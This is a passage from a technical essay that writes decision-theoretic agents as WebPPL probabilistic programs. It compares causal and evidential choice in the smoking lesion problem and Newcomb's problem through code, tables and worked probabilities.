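One remedy, which predates the usual statement of the problem, is to replace the utility function with a random "success event" whose probability is proportional to utility, and then condition on success. In *Probabilistic inference as a model of planned behavior*, Toussaint traces this approach to work on influence diagrams, which are drawings of decision problems.

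To do this for Tom, shift his utilities so that the worst is zero and divide by the range. Levine also conditions on a yes-or-no event, but gives it a probability of exp(reward), after subtracting a constant if necessary to keep this below 1. The two schemes treat the same meals very differently:

| Meal | Utility | Success probability, proportional | Success probability, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
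| Bad | −10 | 0 | 0.00000002 |
| Good | 6 | 0.89 | 0.14 |
| Spectacular | 8 | 1 | 1 |

In the proportional scheme, success has probability 0.73 at the Italian restaurant and 0.85 at the French one. These are the expected utilities, 3.2 and 5.3, rescaled, so a single query that conditions on success ranks the restaurants correctly. This query also keeps a disproportionate number of lucky runs, and it discards every run with a bad meal. Conditioning on success along with the chance events therefore does not reverse the ranking by itself. The reversal comes from exponentiating the utility of each outcome.

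Under the proportional scheme, Tom would pick French with a probability of only 0.85/(0.85 + 0.73), or 0.54, and this number depends on where the programmer puts the zero of the utility scale. Toussaint's own method avoids both problems by searching for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that makes success most probable. That policy also maximises expected reward.

### Holding the chance events fixed

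Levine explains the optimism of exact inference as a kind of imaginary control. The agent chooses its actions and also, at a price, bends the probabilities of what follows. We can compute the price for Tom. Let the program replace the true meal probabilities P(o | a) with any others, r(o | a), and charge it

Σ r(o | a) · log(r(o | a) / P(o | a))

which measures how far r departs from P. At alpha = 1, the best replacement for the Italian restaurant is the right-hand column of the earlier table of meals. It raises average utility from 3.2 to 7.42 and costs 0.69, which leaves 6.73. For the French restaurant the figures are 6.58 and 0.34, which leave 6.24. These are exactly the one-query agent's values.

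Levine's remedy is to forbid the replacement. It uses variational inference, which approximates a distribution by searching a restricted family for the closest member. Levine restricts the family to distributions in which chance events keep their true probabilities and only the choice of action can vary. For a single choice, the program then looks for action probabilities q(a) that maximise

Σ q(a) · (alpha · E[u | a] − log(q(a) / prior(a)))

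The meal probabilities cancel out of the penalty because they are the same on both sides. The maximum is at q(a) ∝ prior(a) · exp(alpha · E[u | a]), which is the two-query rule, so Tom again eats French with probability 0.89. An outcome query has the same effect because it finishes averaging before any scoring starts.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) presents the same correction and calls the optimism "an artifact of exact inference in the model, not a feature". This description is fair if the rewards are meant as ordinary utilities.

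### Planning as its own type of inference

*What type of inference is planning?* treats the appetite for risk as a setting to choose. It defines the value of the best policy as

(1/λ) · log E[exp(λ · total reward)]

where λ is a positive number that plays the part of alpha. The main theorem shows that finding this value is a variational problem, and that it differs from the standard types of inference only in how it weighs the entropy, or randomness, of actions and states. The problem is also concave, so it has no false peaks for an algorithm to get stuck on.

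This doesn't remove the preference for risk. At λ = 1, the best policy for Tom is to eat Italian every time, since 838 is more than 512. He switches to French only when λ falls below about 0.35. The paper proves that the objective becomes ordinary expected reward as λ goes to zero, where the problem turns into a linear program. Nuijten and colleagues' summary, that the correction essentially turns inference into maximising expected reward, is true only in this limit. *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (2026) restates the theorem and links different values of λ to different attitudes to risk.

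The 2024 paper objects that Levine's restriction generally prevents a program from finding the best solution to the original problem. This is true if the original problem is to maximise exponential utility. In Tom's case, the best solution to that problem is the Italian restaurant, but a programmer who wanted to maximise expected utility would not want the program to choose it.

The paper's experiments give little evidence about risk. One compared types of inference on 5,000 small artificial problems. The new method's approximate algorithm did best when the dynamics were very random, while some standard types did better when the dynamics were nearly deterministic. But the reward was all-or-nothing, so exponential utility and expected reward would rank policies identically. Another experiment used six sets of tasks from a 2011 planning competition, with λ close to zero. The method was competitive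 on the four most predictable sets and clearly beat a strong rival on the other two. The paper attributes such gaps to the rival's weaker ability to react to events as they unfold.

### Inferring a policy

Tolpin arrives at expected reward differently, using a Markov decision process (MDP), a standard model of an agent acting step by step in a random world. Tolpin infers only the policy and sets the logarithm of its weight to its expected total reward. This averages reward over chance events before applying the exponential, so a policy gains no extra weight from having a more variable reward. For a single choice with a uniform prior, this is the two-query agent at alpha = 1.

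One of Tolpin's experiments shows how an approximation can bring back the optimism. The algorithm runs ten simulations in parallel and favours those with high rewards. In a small grid world, an agent starts next to a swamp worth −5, near a goal worth 5, and half its moves slip sideways. The safe move is away from the swamp. The inferred policy mostly made that move when the simulations shared the same random slips, but often took the shortest path and risked the swamp when each simulation had its own. Tolpin shares the slips so that the weights reflect differences between policies rather than luck. The result suggests that a correct formula isn't enough if the algorithm can still select lucky simulations.

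### Whether to use exponential scores at all

Tolpin and Dobkin have a broader objection, which also applies to the two-query agent. A rational agent maximises expected utility, so they see no clear reason for it to choose actions in proportion to an exponential. The usual defence is that softmax describes people who make mistakes, but Tolpin and Dobkin reply that varied behaviour needn't be mistaken. For example, Bob might eat scrambled eggs on 60% of mornings and porridge on the rest. He would probably be less happy if someone made him eat eggs every day because a model had given eggs the higher reward.

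The breakfast example isn't decisive, because a strict maximiser would also vary its breakfast if porridge became more appealing after several days of eggs. But the objection does show that alpha can hide a modelling decision, since the same choice frequencies could come from errors, a liking for variety, or something the modeller left out.

The alternative describes preferences directly as probabilities. Suppose Alice would go to the first bar 55% of the time if she didn't care about Bob, and would join him 90% of the time if she knew where he was and liked the bars equally. The program scores each bar by averaging the logarithms of these preference probabilities over Bob's possible locations. If Bob goes to the first bar 55% of the time, Alice goes there with probability 0.60.

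Tolpin and Dobkin show that this is the same as softmax with the log-odds of the preference probabilities as rewards. Their program averages over Bob's location before exponentiating, so it follows the two-query rule and avoids the optimism they criticised. In the 2026 paper, Tolpin explicitly uses an exponential of expected reward and interprets the resulting randomness as uncertainty about what the agent prefers.

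## What happens when a hidden cause affects both the action and the outcome?

In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion causes both smoking and cancer. Because the action now has a cause, the proof that causal and evidential values agree no longer applies. A program can use the lesion in two places, to produce the action and to work out the outcome, so a programmer who adds it to the standard agent has to decide whether both places refer to the same lesion. At alpha = 1, the agent smokes with probability 0.73, 0.40 or 0.007, depending on that decision and one other line of code.

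All the programs below start from these definitions, which use the same numbers as before:

```
var alpha = 1;
var hasLesion = function() { return flip(0.5); };
var habit = function(lesion) { return flip(lesion ? 0.8 : 0.2); };
var utility = function(smoke, lesion) {
  return (smoke ? 1 : 0) - (lesion ? 10 : 0);
};
```

The function `habit` describes how often people with and without the lesion smoke. The function `hasLesion` makes a new random draw each time it is called, so a program that uses the same lesion in two places has to call it once and reuse the stored result. *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* makes the same distinction in its algebra, where throwing a coin twice differs from throwing it once and copying the result.

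### Redrawing the lesion

The first program is a two-query agent whose action comes from the habit:

```
var redrawing = Infer({ model() {
  var smoke = habit(hasLesion());
  var expectedUtility = expectation(Infer({ model() {
    return utility(smoke, hasLesion());
  }}));
  factor(alpha * expectedUtility);
  return smoke;
}});
```

The choice query draws a lesion to find out which habit applies, and the habit returns true or false. The outcome query receives only that true or false. It then calls `hasLesion` again and gets a lesion with probability 0.5, whatever the first call returned. The expected utility is −4 for smoking and −5 for abstaining, which are the causal values. Averaged over the lesion, the habit smokes half the time, so it favours neither action, and the agent smokes with probability

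e^−4 / (e^−4 + e^−5) ≈ 0.73

This program has no `do` operator, but it still removes the arrow from the lesion to smoking. A function call passes on a value without its history, so the outcome query receives `true` with no record that a lesion helped produce it.

Smoking is still evidence of a lesion in the choice query, where the first call returned a lesion in 80% of the runs in which the agent smokes. Neal (2026) notes in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that an outside observer who learns that someone has decided to smoke should expect that person to get cancer. A programmer could reach the same conclusion by making the choice query return its lesion along with the action. The evidence doesn't affect the agent's expected utility, because that depends on a different lesion.

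A reader of the textbook would probably also redraw the hidden cause. In StampyAI's copy of the chapter, the code for the Monty Hall exercise draws the car's position inside the outcome query, again for each candidate action. This is harmless there because nothing hidden influences whether Alice switches. Someone who followed the same pattern for the lesion problem would get a causal agent without having thought about decision theory.

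### Conditioning on the action

The second program moves the habit into the outcome query and draws the candidate action from a fair coin:

```
var conditioning = Infer({ model() {
  var smoke = flip(0.5);
  var expectedUtility = expectation(Infer({ model() {
    var lesion = hasLesion();
    condition(habit(lesion) === smoke);
    return utility(smoke, lesion);
  }}));
  factor(alpha * expectedUtility);
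  return smoke;
}});
```

When the candidate action is smoking, the outcome query samples whether a person has the lesion, simulates what that person would do out of habit, and discards the run if they abstain. The lesion is present in four fifths of the remaining runs, compared with one fifth when the candidate action is abstaining. The expected utilities are −7 for smoking and −2 for abstaining, which match those of evidential decision theory, and the agent smokes with probability 1/(1 + e^5), or about 0.007.

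Both programs average over the lesion inside the outcome query, and they differ only in the weights. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* writes the contrast in terms of a hidden state s, which here is the presence or absence of the lesion:

causal value of a = Σ P(s) · U(s, a)

evidential value of a = Σ P(s | a) · U(s, a)

Its appendix works through a case with the same numbers as here, but with petting a kitten in place of smoking and a parasite in place of the lesion, and gets the same four values.

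The condition has an effect only if the habit depends on the lesion. If `habit` ignored its argument, the surviving runs would contain the lesion half the time for either action, and this program would smoke with probability 0.73 too. *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* remarks that the usual statement of the problem leaves the link between wanting to smoke and smoking implicit, but a program has to specify it. If a programmer makes the lesion cause a desire and then draws the action independently of that desire, the theories agree.

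When the stakes are high, though, even a weak link between the lesion and smoking can give abstaining the higher evidential value. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) value smoking at 1,000 and escaping cancer at 1,000,000, and suppose that 99% of people with the lesion get cancer and 1% of the others do. Abstaining then has the higher evidential value if the lesion is more than about 0.1 percentage points more common among smokers than among abstainers. If half of people have the lesion, a smoking probability of 0.501 with it and 0.499 without it is enough to meet that condition.

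The habit doesn't have to be a craving. Neal describes a version of the story in which everyone wants to smoke equally and knows the facts, including that a trial that assigned smoking at random found no effect on cancer. The lesion instead makes people more likely to use a decision rule that recommends smoking. The outcome query would be the same, since it uses only the rates 0.8 and 0.2, not the mechanism behind them.

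The philosopher Arif Ahmed called a lesion of this kind absurd, because a realistic one would also promote smoking among people who had never heard of the correlation, and the causal and evidential rules give those people the same advice. Neal accepts this for Ahmed's version but replies that we can just as easily imagine a world where everyone has heard of the correlation. Evidential decision theory seems to recommend abstaining in that world, but Neal thinks people should smoke anyway, because they know what causes what.

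### Sharing one lesion

The third program is the shortest. It draws one lesion and uses it for both the habit and the outcome:

```
var sharing = Infer({ model() {
  var lesion = hasLesion();
  var smoke = habit(lesion);
  factor(alpha * utility(smoke, lesion));
  return smoke;
}});
```

This looks like the most faithful translation of the story, since each run contains one person with one body. It also looks evidential, because smoking and cancer are correlated across its runs just as they are in the population. With only four kinds of run, we can write out the whole calculation at alpha = 1:

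| Run | Probability before scoring | Utility | Weight after scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion, smokes | 0.4 | −9 | 0.00005 |
| Lesion, abstains | 0.1 | −10 | 0.000005 |
| No lesion, smokes | 0.1 | 1 | 0.272 |
| No lesion, abstains | 0.4 | 0 | 0.400 |

Runs in which the agent smokes have 0.272 of the total weight of 0.672, so the agent smokes with probability 0.40, compared with 0.73 for the causal agent and 0.007 for the evidential agent.

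Scoring lowers the probability of the lesion from 0.5 to about 0.00008, although the lesion comes first in the program and nothing the agent does can affect it. The one-query agent is again optimistic, this time about a hidden cause. *Patterns of inference*, a chapter of an online textbook on Church, explains that information runs in both directions even though causal influence runs in only one.

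In the runs that remain, smoking is harmless and adds 1 to utility. What holds the agent back is that people without the lesion seldom smoke. Their odds of smoking are 1 to 4 by habit, and scoring multiplies those odds by e^alpha. The agent is about equally likely to smoke or abstain when e^alpha = 4, at an alpha of about 1.39, and above that it usually smokes:

| alpha | Redrawing | Conditioning | Sharing |
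|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.007 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.00005 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.99 | practically 0 | 0.97 |

An evidential agent would become more certain to abstain as alpha, the weight on utility, increased. The sharing program follows the same trend when alpha is very small, because a weak score leaves the lesion's probability nearly unchanged. At larger values of alpha, the trend reverses and the program becomes less likely to abstain. If cancer cost 1,000 units instead of 10, the gap between the evidential values would grow from 5 to 599, but the sharing program would still smoke with probability 0.40, since its runs with the lesion already have almost no weight.

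The program combines two departures from causal choice, and we can switch them on one at a time. It uses P(o | a), as the evidential agent does, because the lesion produces both the action and the outcome. And it follows the one-query rule, which exponentiates utility before averaging. At alpha = 1 the four combinations smoke with these probabilities:

| | Average, then exponentiate | Exponentiate, then average |
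|---|---|---|
| Lesion independent of the action | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Lesion correlated with the action | 0.007 | 0.40 |

The top row has the same number twice only because smoking in this problem adds exactly 1 whether or not the lesion is present, so the lesion's contribution cancels. Suppose instead that taking a pill lowers the score by 1 unit and prevents the cancer, and that the program draws the decision to take it from a fair coin. Going without the pill lowers the score by 5 units on average, so both theories recommend taking it, and a two-query agent does so with probability 0.98. A program that draws one lesion in the choice query and scores the result takes the pill with probability 0.42 at alpha = 1 and only 0.01 at alpha = 5, because its high-scoring runs are those of healthy people who didn't take the pill. So this sharing program isn't a causal agent either, even though at high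 alpha it smokes as a causal agent would.

The result depends on which query draws the lesion, so adding an outcome query wouldn't fix the problem if the choice query still drew the lesion and passed it on with the action. The outcome query would have nothing left to average. It would return −9, −10, 1 or 0, and the choice query would score those numbers exactly as before.

The result could also mislead someone who fits such a model to behaviour. *Analyzing Bayesian cognitive models*, a short tutorial, infers alpha from a list of restaurant choices, initially assuming that all values between 0 and 5 are equally likely. Suppose a researcher collected many choices from the sharing program at alpha = 1, and 40% of them were to smoke. Within that range, the redrawing program would fit best at alpha = 0 and the conditioning program at about 0.08. With either program, the researcher would conclude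 that the agent hardly cares about utility, even though it has the same alpha as the other two programs had and differs from them in structure.

### What the programs expect and what they get

Each of these programs implies an average utility for the person who follows it, which we can compare with the true average. In the story, half of all people have the lesion regardless of how they choose, so the true average is −5 plus the probability of smoking.

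| Program, alpha = 1 | Average utility the program computes | Average utility in the story |
|---|---|---|
| Redrawing | −4.27 | −4.27 |
| Conditioning | −2.03 | −4.99 |
| Sharing | 0.40 | −4.60 |

Yudkowsky and Soares judge decision theories by this kind of average over many repetitions, and by that measure causal decision theory does better than evidential decision theory in the lesion problem. The redrawing program has the highest average of the three programs here for the same reason, and it's the only one whose forecast is right.

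The conditioning program's error comes from the habit in its outcome query, which describes a population where half the people smoke, while the agent smokes less than one time in a hundred. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* explicitly accepts this kind of mismatch. It gives the agent a model in which its own actions are uncertain, even though its policy is fixed, and assumes that the model is still accurate in the respects that matter. The result here depends heavily on that assumption. If everyone chose by the conditioning program, nearly everyone would abstain, and about half of the abstainers would have the lesion rather than a fifth. An evidential theorist could fairly answer that this is no longer the population in the problem.

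### An agent that knows about the lesion

The fourth program receives the lesion as an argument and draws its action from a fair coin:

```
var informed = function(lesion) {
  return Infer({ model() {
    var smoke = flip(0.5);
    factor(alpha * utility(smoke, lesion));
    return smoke;
  }});
};
```

With the lesion, smoking has a utility of −9 and not smoking has a utility of −10. Without it, the utilities are 1 and 0. Smoking is better by 1 in both cases, so `informed(true)` and `informed(false)` both smoke with probability 0.73. Like the sharing program, this program scores utility in the choice query, but the scoring can't make the lesion less likely because the query samples only the action.

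Once the agent knows whether it has the lesion, conditioning on the action would make no difference, because P(s | a) and P(s) are both 1 for the actual state. Neal likewise argues that a common cause can make someone's choice informative to them only if they are unsure about that cause before choosing. The tickle defence relies on the same fact.

The textbook's standard agent is also a function that takes a state as its argument. Making the lesion part of that state gives the informed program, and letting the outcome query draw the lesion gives the redrawing program. Both programs are natural extensions of the book's code, and both smoke with probability 0.73.

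Sometimes a modeller wants one query to draw a variable that another query treats as known. In *social cognition*, an observer doesn't know how a vending machine works but thinks that Sally does. The observer query draws the machine's probabilities and passes them into Sally's choice query, so in every run she knows the machine she is using. The version in *Inference about inference* includes a machine whose behaviour depends on how many times she presses its one button. It uses the operator `mem` to store a random function's results, so that the machine gives a cookie with the same probability each time the program evaluates the same sequence of presses. Sharing the variable is right in these examples because Sally has the knowledge. In the lesion problem, the agent is supposed to be ignorant of the hidden cause, but the sharing program scores each run as though the agent knew it.

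### The two roles of a habit

The word "habit" covers two different jobs in these programs. In the redrawing program, the habit supplies the action prior, and in the conditioning program it supplies evidence about the lesion. For a two-query agent we can separate the two by writing the choice as log-odds:

log(P(smoke) / P(abstain)) = log(prior(smoke) / prior(abstain)) + alpha · (value of smoking − value of abstaining)

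A habit that acts as the action prior changes the first term. *social cognition* uses the action prior to represent effort. In its one-button example, Sally can press the button once, twice or three times, with prior probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. For a two-query agent at alpha = 1, favoring one press over two by 0.7 to 0.2 has the same effect as adding 1.25 units of utility to the single press. The prior biases Sally's choice but carries no information about the machine, because it's the same for every machine.

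A habit that acts as evidence changes the second term instead, through the probabilities used to compute the values. The lesion habit does this job alone, since it averages out to a fair coin and leaves the first term at zero. A habit that makes everyone smoke with probability 0.9, lesion or no lesion, does the opposite job alone:

| Habit | Redrawing program | Conditioning program |
|---|---|---|
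| 0.8 with the lesion, 0.2 without | 0.73 | 0.007 |
| 0.9 for everyone | 0.96 | 0.73 |

Habits can make a causal agent look evidential. If only one person in ten had the lesion, and the smoking rates were still 0.8 with it and 0.2 without it, 26% of people would smoke by habit. The redrawing program would then smoke with probability 0.49, even though its causal values still favour smoking by 1. Someone who saw only the 0.49 might think the agent was abstaining to avoid bad news. Raising alpha reveals the difference, because alpha multiplies the values but not the prior. At alpha = 5 the redrawing program smokes with probability 0.98, while an agent that used the habit as evidence would almost never smoke.

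If we replace the fair coin in the informed program with `habit(lesion)`, so that the habit supplies the action prior, the agent's choice does depend on the lesion. It smokes with probability 0.92 when it has the lesion and 0.40 when it doesn't. The agent still isn't treating its action as evidence about the lesion, because it already knows whether it has one. The sharing program also smokes with probability 0.40, because almost all the runs that remain after scoring are of people without the lesion.

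### How to read such a program

You can tell which decision theory a program follows from where it samples the common cause and how it supposes the action when it computes the outcome.

If the outcome query draws the common cause and takes the action as an argument, the program computes causal values. If that query instead draws the cause, generates an action from it and conditions on that action matching the candidate, the program computes evidential values. If the choice query draws the cause and then scores utilities that depend on it, the scoring changes the cause's probability, and the program follows neither theory. If the cause is a known value supplied from outside the agent, the two theories agree, and any remaining influence of the habit is bias.

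The programmer may also leave the common cause, the lesion, out of the program and copy the cancer rates of smokers and abstainers from a survey into the transition function. The program then makes the same mistake as the one that bought hair dye. Although it passes the action as an argument, its expected utilities are −7 for smoking and −2 for abstaining, so it smokes with probability 0.007.

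## What happens when a prediction matches the action?

Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969, has a predictor in place of the lesion. In Di Lavore and colleagues' statement of the problem, one box contains $1 and a second contains either $10 or nothing. The agent can take both boxes or only the second. Before the agent chooses, the predictor puts $10 in the second box only if it predicts that the agent will take only that box. In the version used here, the predictor is right 80% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes.

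| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | 10 | 0 |
| Agent takes two boxes | 11 | 1 |

The case for taking one box is that people who do so usually get $10, while people who take both usually get $1. But the predictor has already made its prediction when the agent chooses, and taking both boxes pays $1 more whichever prediction it made. In Wolpert and Benford (2018), *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?*, Benford, who worked with the physicist William Newcomb, recalls that Newcomb would have taken one box. Nozick found that people divided almost evenly, and that each side tended to think the other was being silly.

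If a dollar is worth one unit of utility, these payoffs are the smoking lesion's utilities with 10 added to each, with "empty box" in place of "lesion" and "two boxes" in place of "smoking". Yudkowsky and Soares credit the philosophers Gibbard and Harper with the insight that renaming turns one problem into the other. Adding a constant to every utility doesn't affect any choice. The evidential values are now 8 for one box and 3 for two, and the causal values are 5 for one box and 6 for two. The new difficulty is that a prediction, unlike a lesion, is about the action, which makes it tempting to compute the prediction from the action.

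### Four places for the prediction

Three of the four programs differ only in how the outcome query gets its prediction:

```
var other = function(a) { return a === 'one' ? 'two' : 'one'; };
var payoff = function(action, prediction) {
  return (action === 'two' ? 1 : 0) + (prediction === 'one' ? 10 : 0);
};

var independent = function(action) {
  var prediction = uniformDraw(['one', 'two']);
  return payoff(action, prediction);
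};

var computed = function(action) {
  var prediction = flip(0.8) ? action : other(action);
  return payoff(action, prediction);
};

var tied = function(action) {
  var prediction = uniformDraw(['one', 'two']);
  condition(flip(prediction === action ? 0.8 : 0.2));
  return payoff(action, prediction);
};
```

A two-query agent runs one of these functions in its outcome query and averages the payoffs. With `independent`, the second box is full half the time whichever action the agent takes, so taking one box yields an average of 0.5 × 10 = 5 and taking both yields 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × 1 = 6.

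With `computed`, the prediction copies the candidate action 80% of the time. Taking one box is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, and taking two boxes is worth 0.2 × 11 + 0.8 × 1 = 3. The third function, `tied`, sets the prediction with a fair coin flip, then keeps 80% of the runs in which the prediction matches the action and 20% of the runs in which it doesn't. Its values are also 8 and 3.

| Where the prediction comes from | Value of one box | Value of two boxes | Probability of one box, alpha = 1 |
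|---|---|---|---|
| `independent`: a separate coin | 5 | 6 | 0.27 |
| `computed`: the candidate action | 8 | 3 | 0.993 |
| `tied`: a coin, then a condition | 8 | 3 | 0.993 |
| A separate run of the agent's code | 2.7 | 3.7 | 0.27 |

Knowing that a program uses forward simulation is not enough to determine which decision theory it follows. Like the program that sends Tom to dinner, the `computed` program takes the action as an argument, runs the world forward and never conditions on anything. Yet it takes one box, as an evidential decision theorist would.

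In the fourth program, the predictor runs a separate copy of the agent's code and predicts whatever that run chooses. The code contains the predictor, so the programmer has to stop the recursion, perhaps with a coin flip after a few levels. The copy never receives the candidate action, so it predicts one box with the same probability m for both candidates. One box is worth 10m and two boxes are worth 10m + 1, so at alpha = 1 the agent takes one box with probability 1/(1 + e), or about 0.27. The agent's choice and the copy's choice match 61% of the time, and would match 80% of the time at an alpha of about 2.06, but the outcome query doesn't take this agreement into account.

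Neal argues that near-perfect prediction would require simulating the chooser's thoughts, and that causal decision theory would then recommend taking one box. On a functionalist view of consciousness, the simulated person's experience is just like the real person's, so the chooser can't tell whether they are real or simulated. Suppose they think the two are equally likely and care about what the real person receives. Taking one box then has a one-half chance of causing the $10 to be there, for an expected gain of $5, and a one-half chance of giving up $1, for an expected loss of $0.50. The fourth program has no such uncertainty, because every run evaluates its choice as though that run were the real one.

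### Newcomb's problem written with observations

Di Lavore and colleagues use the method of `tied`. In their language, an arrow draws a value, and OBSERVE works like `condition`. Their program for the 80% predictor has these steps:

1. Draw the prediction from a fair coin.
2. Draw the choice from another fair coin.
3. Draw whether the prediction counts as correct, with probability 4/5 if the two match and 1/5 if they differ.
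4. Observe that it counts as correct.
5. Look up the payoff.
6. Observe that the choice was the candidate action.
7. Return the payoff.

After step 2, all four combinations have weight 1/4. Step 4 lowers the weights:

| Prediction | Choice | Weight after step 2 | Weight after step 4 | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box | One box | 1/4 | 1/5 | 10 |
| Two boxes | One box | 1/4 | 1/20 | 0 |
| One box | Two boxes | 1/4 | 1/20 | 11 |
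| Two boxes | Two boxes | 1/4 | 1/5 | 1 |

If the candidate is one box, step 6 keeps the first two rows, whose weights add up to 1/4. Rescaling them gives $10 with probability 4/5 and nothing with probability 1/5, for an average of $8. If the candidate is two boxes, the last two rows give $1 with probability 4/5 and $11 with probability 1/5, for an average of $3. (The paper's text mislabels the two-box choice at one point, but its calculation is correct.) With a perfect predictor, the averages would be $10 and $1, and the paper concludes that one-boxing makes less sense when the predictor is imperfect. By evidential reasoning, one-boxing is still the better choice at any accuracy above 55%.

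The 80% accuracy depends on the fair coin in step 1. Step 4 multiplies the odds of a matching prediction by four, which gives 80% only if the odds start out even. Suppose the program drew "one box" as the prediction only once in a hundred times. An agent who took one box would then find the $10 less than 4% of the time. One box would be worth about 0.39 and two boxes about 1.03, so two boxes would be the better choice under the same observe statement. The `computed` program doesn't have this problem, because its 0.8 is the predictor's accuracy by definition.

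The earlier paper by two of the same researchers, *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories*, has a short program in the language Haskell for a perfect predictor. Translated into WebPPL, with the payoffs used here, it is:

```
var newcomb = function(x) {
  return Infer({ model() {
    var a = uniformDraw(['one', 'two']);
    var p = uniformDraw(['one', 'two']);
    condition(a === p);
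    condition(a === x);
    return payoff(a, p);
  }});
};
```

The first two lines inside the query draw an action and a prediction independently. The next line discards every run in which the predictor is wrong, and the one after it discards every run in which the agent doesn't take the candidate action x. The last line returns the payoff. `newcomb` therefore serves as an outcome query, and in the original an `argmax` function then picks the x with the highest expected payoff, which is one box. The Haskell version opens with the keyword `do`, which only introduces a sequence of steps. Di Lavore and colleagues point out that it is unrelated to Pearl's operator, and they chose the name "arrow notation" to avoid the confusion.

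The 2023 paper uses category theory largely to support the line `condition(a === p)`. Markov categories, an algebra for random processes, can express the predictor, the agent and the payoffs, but they can't express the requirement, imposed afterwards, that the prediction match the action. The paper therefore adds an operation that compares two values and fails when they differ. An extended version, *Partial Markov Categories* (2025), has a new section on exact observations of this kind.

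The 2023 paper's slogan for evidential decision theory is to find the action that is evidence for the best possible outcome, but this doesn't always agree with the paper's formal definition. With an 80% predictor, the best possible outcome is $11, which an agent can get only by taking both boxes, so the slogan read literally favours two boxes. The formal definition constrains the action to equal x, rescales the probabilities, takes the average utility, and picks the x with the highest average. That average is the evidential value, and it is higher for one box.

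### Observing first or intervening first

These two papers' programs contain draws, observations and a final return, but no interventions. An axiom of arrow notation lets two statements swap places if neither uses the other's result. The draws of the prediction and the choice can therefore be swapped, even though the prediction comes first in the story. *Algorithms for Causal Reasoning in Probability Trees* (2020) notes that the order makes no difference among several observations or among several interventions. The order matters when a program mixes the two.

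The `tied` function intervenes and then observes. The caller sets the action, and the condition then selects predictions that fit it. Most of the surviving runs have a full box when the action is "one" and an empty box when it is "two". This is why the proof that the causal and evidential values agree excluded conditions that mention the action.

To observe first, the programmer has to finish conditioning before the candidate action arrives:

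```
var observeFirst = function(action) {
  var prediction = sample(Infer({ model() {
    var guess = uniformDraw(['one', 'two']);
    var choice = uniformDraw(['one', 'two']);
    condition(flip(guess === choice ? 0.8 : 0.2));
    return guess;
  }}));
  return payoff(action, prediction);
};
```

The inner query contains the same observation as before, and the program draws the choice inside it. The two matching pairs are equally likely, so the query returns "one" half the time. The function then sets the action, which can no longer affect the prediction, so one box is worth 5 and two boxes are worth 6. The agent now prefers two boxes, although the condition, coins and payoffs are the same as in `tied`.

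Counterfactual questions, such as the one about the hare's first jump, also start with the observation. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) follows the same order for ordinary interventional counterfactuals. Suppose somebody took one box and hasn't opened it yet. Given their choice, the probability that the predictor expected one box is 0.8, so they can expect $8. If they had taken both boxes, with the prediction unchanged, they could expect 0.8 × 11 + 0.2 × 1 = $9. Someone who took both can expect $3 and would have expected $2 from one box. In each case, taking both boxes is worth $1 more, which is the advantage the causal theorist has in mind.

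The terminology is easy to get wrong. *Would life be more interesting if I were in AI?* (2023) describes a counterfactual question as asking how probable an event would have been if we had intervened before observing the evidence. "Before" refers to the order of events in the imagined history, but the calculation must account for the evidence before applying the intervention. *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) criticizes Pearl's book for using its notation inconsistently across these two orders. This is harmless, it says, if there is no observation, or if the model is deterministic and the observation determines all the background facts. Newcomb's problem meets neither condition, because "the predictor is usually right" is an observation that doesn't determine the prediction.

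Whether the observe statement should come before or after supposing an action depends on what it represents. If it records the predictor's past success, it is evidence about how the world already is, and a causal decision theorist would use it before supposing an action. If it is a rule that must hold for every action the agent considers, it belongs after the supposition. "The predictor is right 80% of the time" could mean either, and I think much of the disagreement over these programs comes from that ambiguity.

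### One joint distribution, two causal answers

If the choice query draws the action from a fair coin, `computed` and `tied` define exactly the same joint distribution over predictions and actions:

| | Action: one box | Action: two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction: one box | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Prediction: two boxes | 0.1 | 0.4 |

No record of predictions and choices, however long, could tell the two programs apart. It also couldn't reveal the causal values. We can generate the table by drawing the action and then a prediction that matches it 80% of the time, or by drawing the prediction and then an action that matches it 80% of the time:

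P(action) · P(prediction | action) = P(prediction) · P(action | prediction)

In both versions, each cell on the diagonal is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The results differ when we intervene to set the action to taking one box. In the first version, the line that computes the prediction from the action stays in place, so the box is full with probability 0.8 and the expected value is 8. In the second, the intervention removes the line that produced the action and doesn't affect the prediction, so the box is full with probability 0.5 and the expected value is 5.

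Wolpert and Benford resolve the paradox using these two decompositions, and give each an imaginary advocate. Fearful thinks the predictor fixes P(prediction | action) and the player chooses P(action). If the player takes one box with probability c, the expected payoff is 8c + 3(1 − c), which is highest at c = 1. Realist thinks the predictor fixes P(prediction) and the player chooses an action independently of it. If the box is full with probability m, the expected payoff is 10m + (1 − c), which is highest at c = 0.

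Wolpert and Benford argue that these are two different games and that nobody can play both at once. If the predictor is right 80% of the time for each action, the prediction can be independent of the action, as in Realist, only if the player always makes the same choice. They conclude that Newcomb's problem is incompletely specified, and that the answer is obvious once we know which game is being played.

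Neal objects that Realist's game leaves out the defining feature of the problem, which is that the predictor has some skill. A prediction can correlate with a choice without being caused by it. This objection seems right. The causal theorist can accept every number in the table above, including the correlation, and still compare the actions using the unconditional probability of a full box, 0.5. The independence in Realist's game applies to the calculation after an intervention and needn't hold in the population.

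The objection doesn't refute Wolpert and Benford's more general observation that a joint distribution can usually be expressed by more than one network of arrows, so the distribution alone doesn't determine which arrow to cut. They also note that their analysis would be the same if the "prediction" came after the choice. A device that watched the agent choose and reported the choice correctly 80% of the time would produce the same table. With such a device, everyone should take one box, because the choice would cause the contents of the second box. The `computed` program accurately models this device, but the two sides disagree about whether it also models the predictor.

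### Supposing the output of an algorithm

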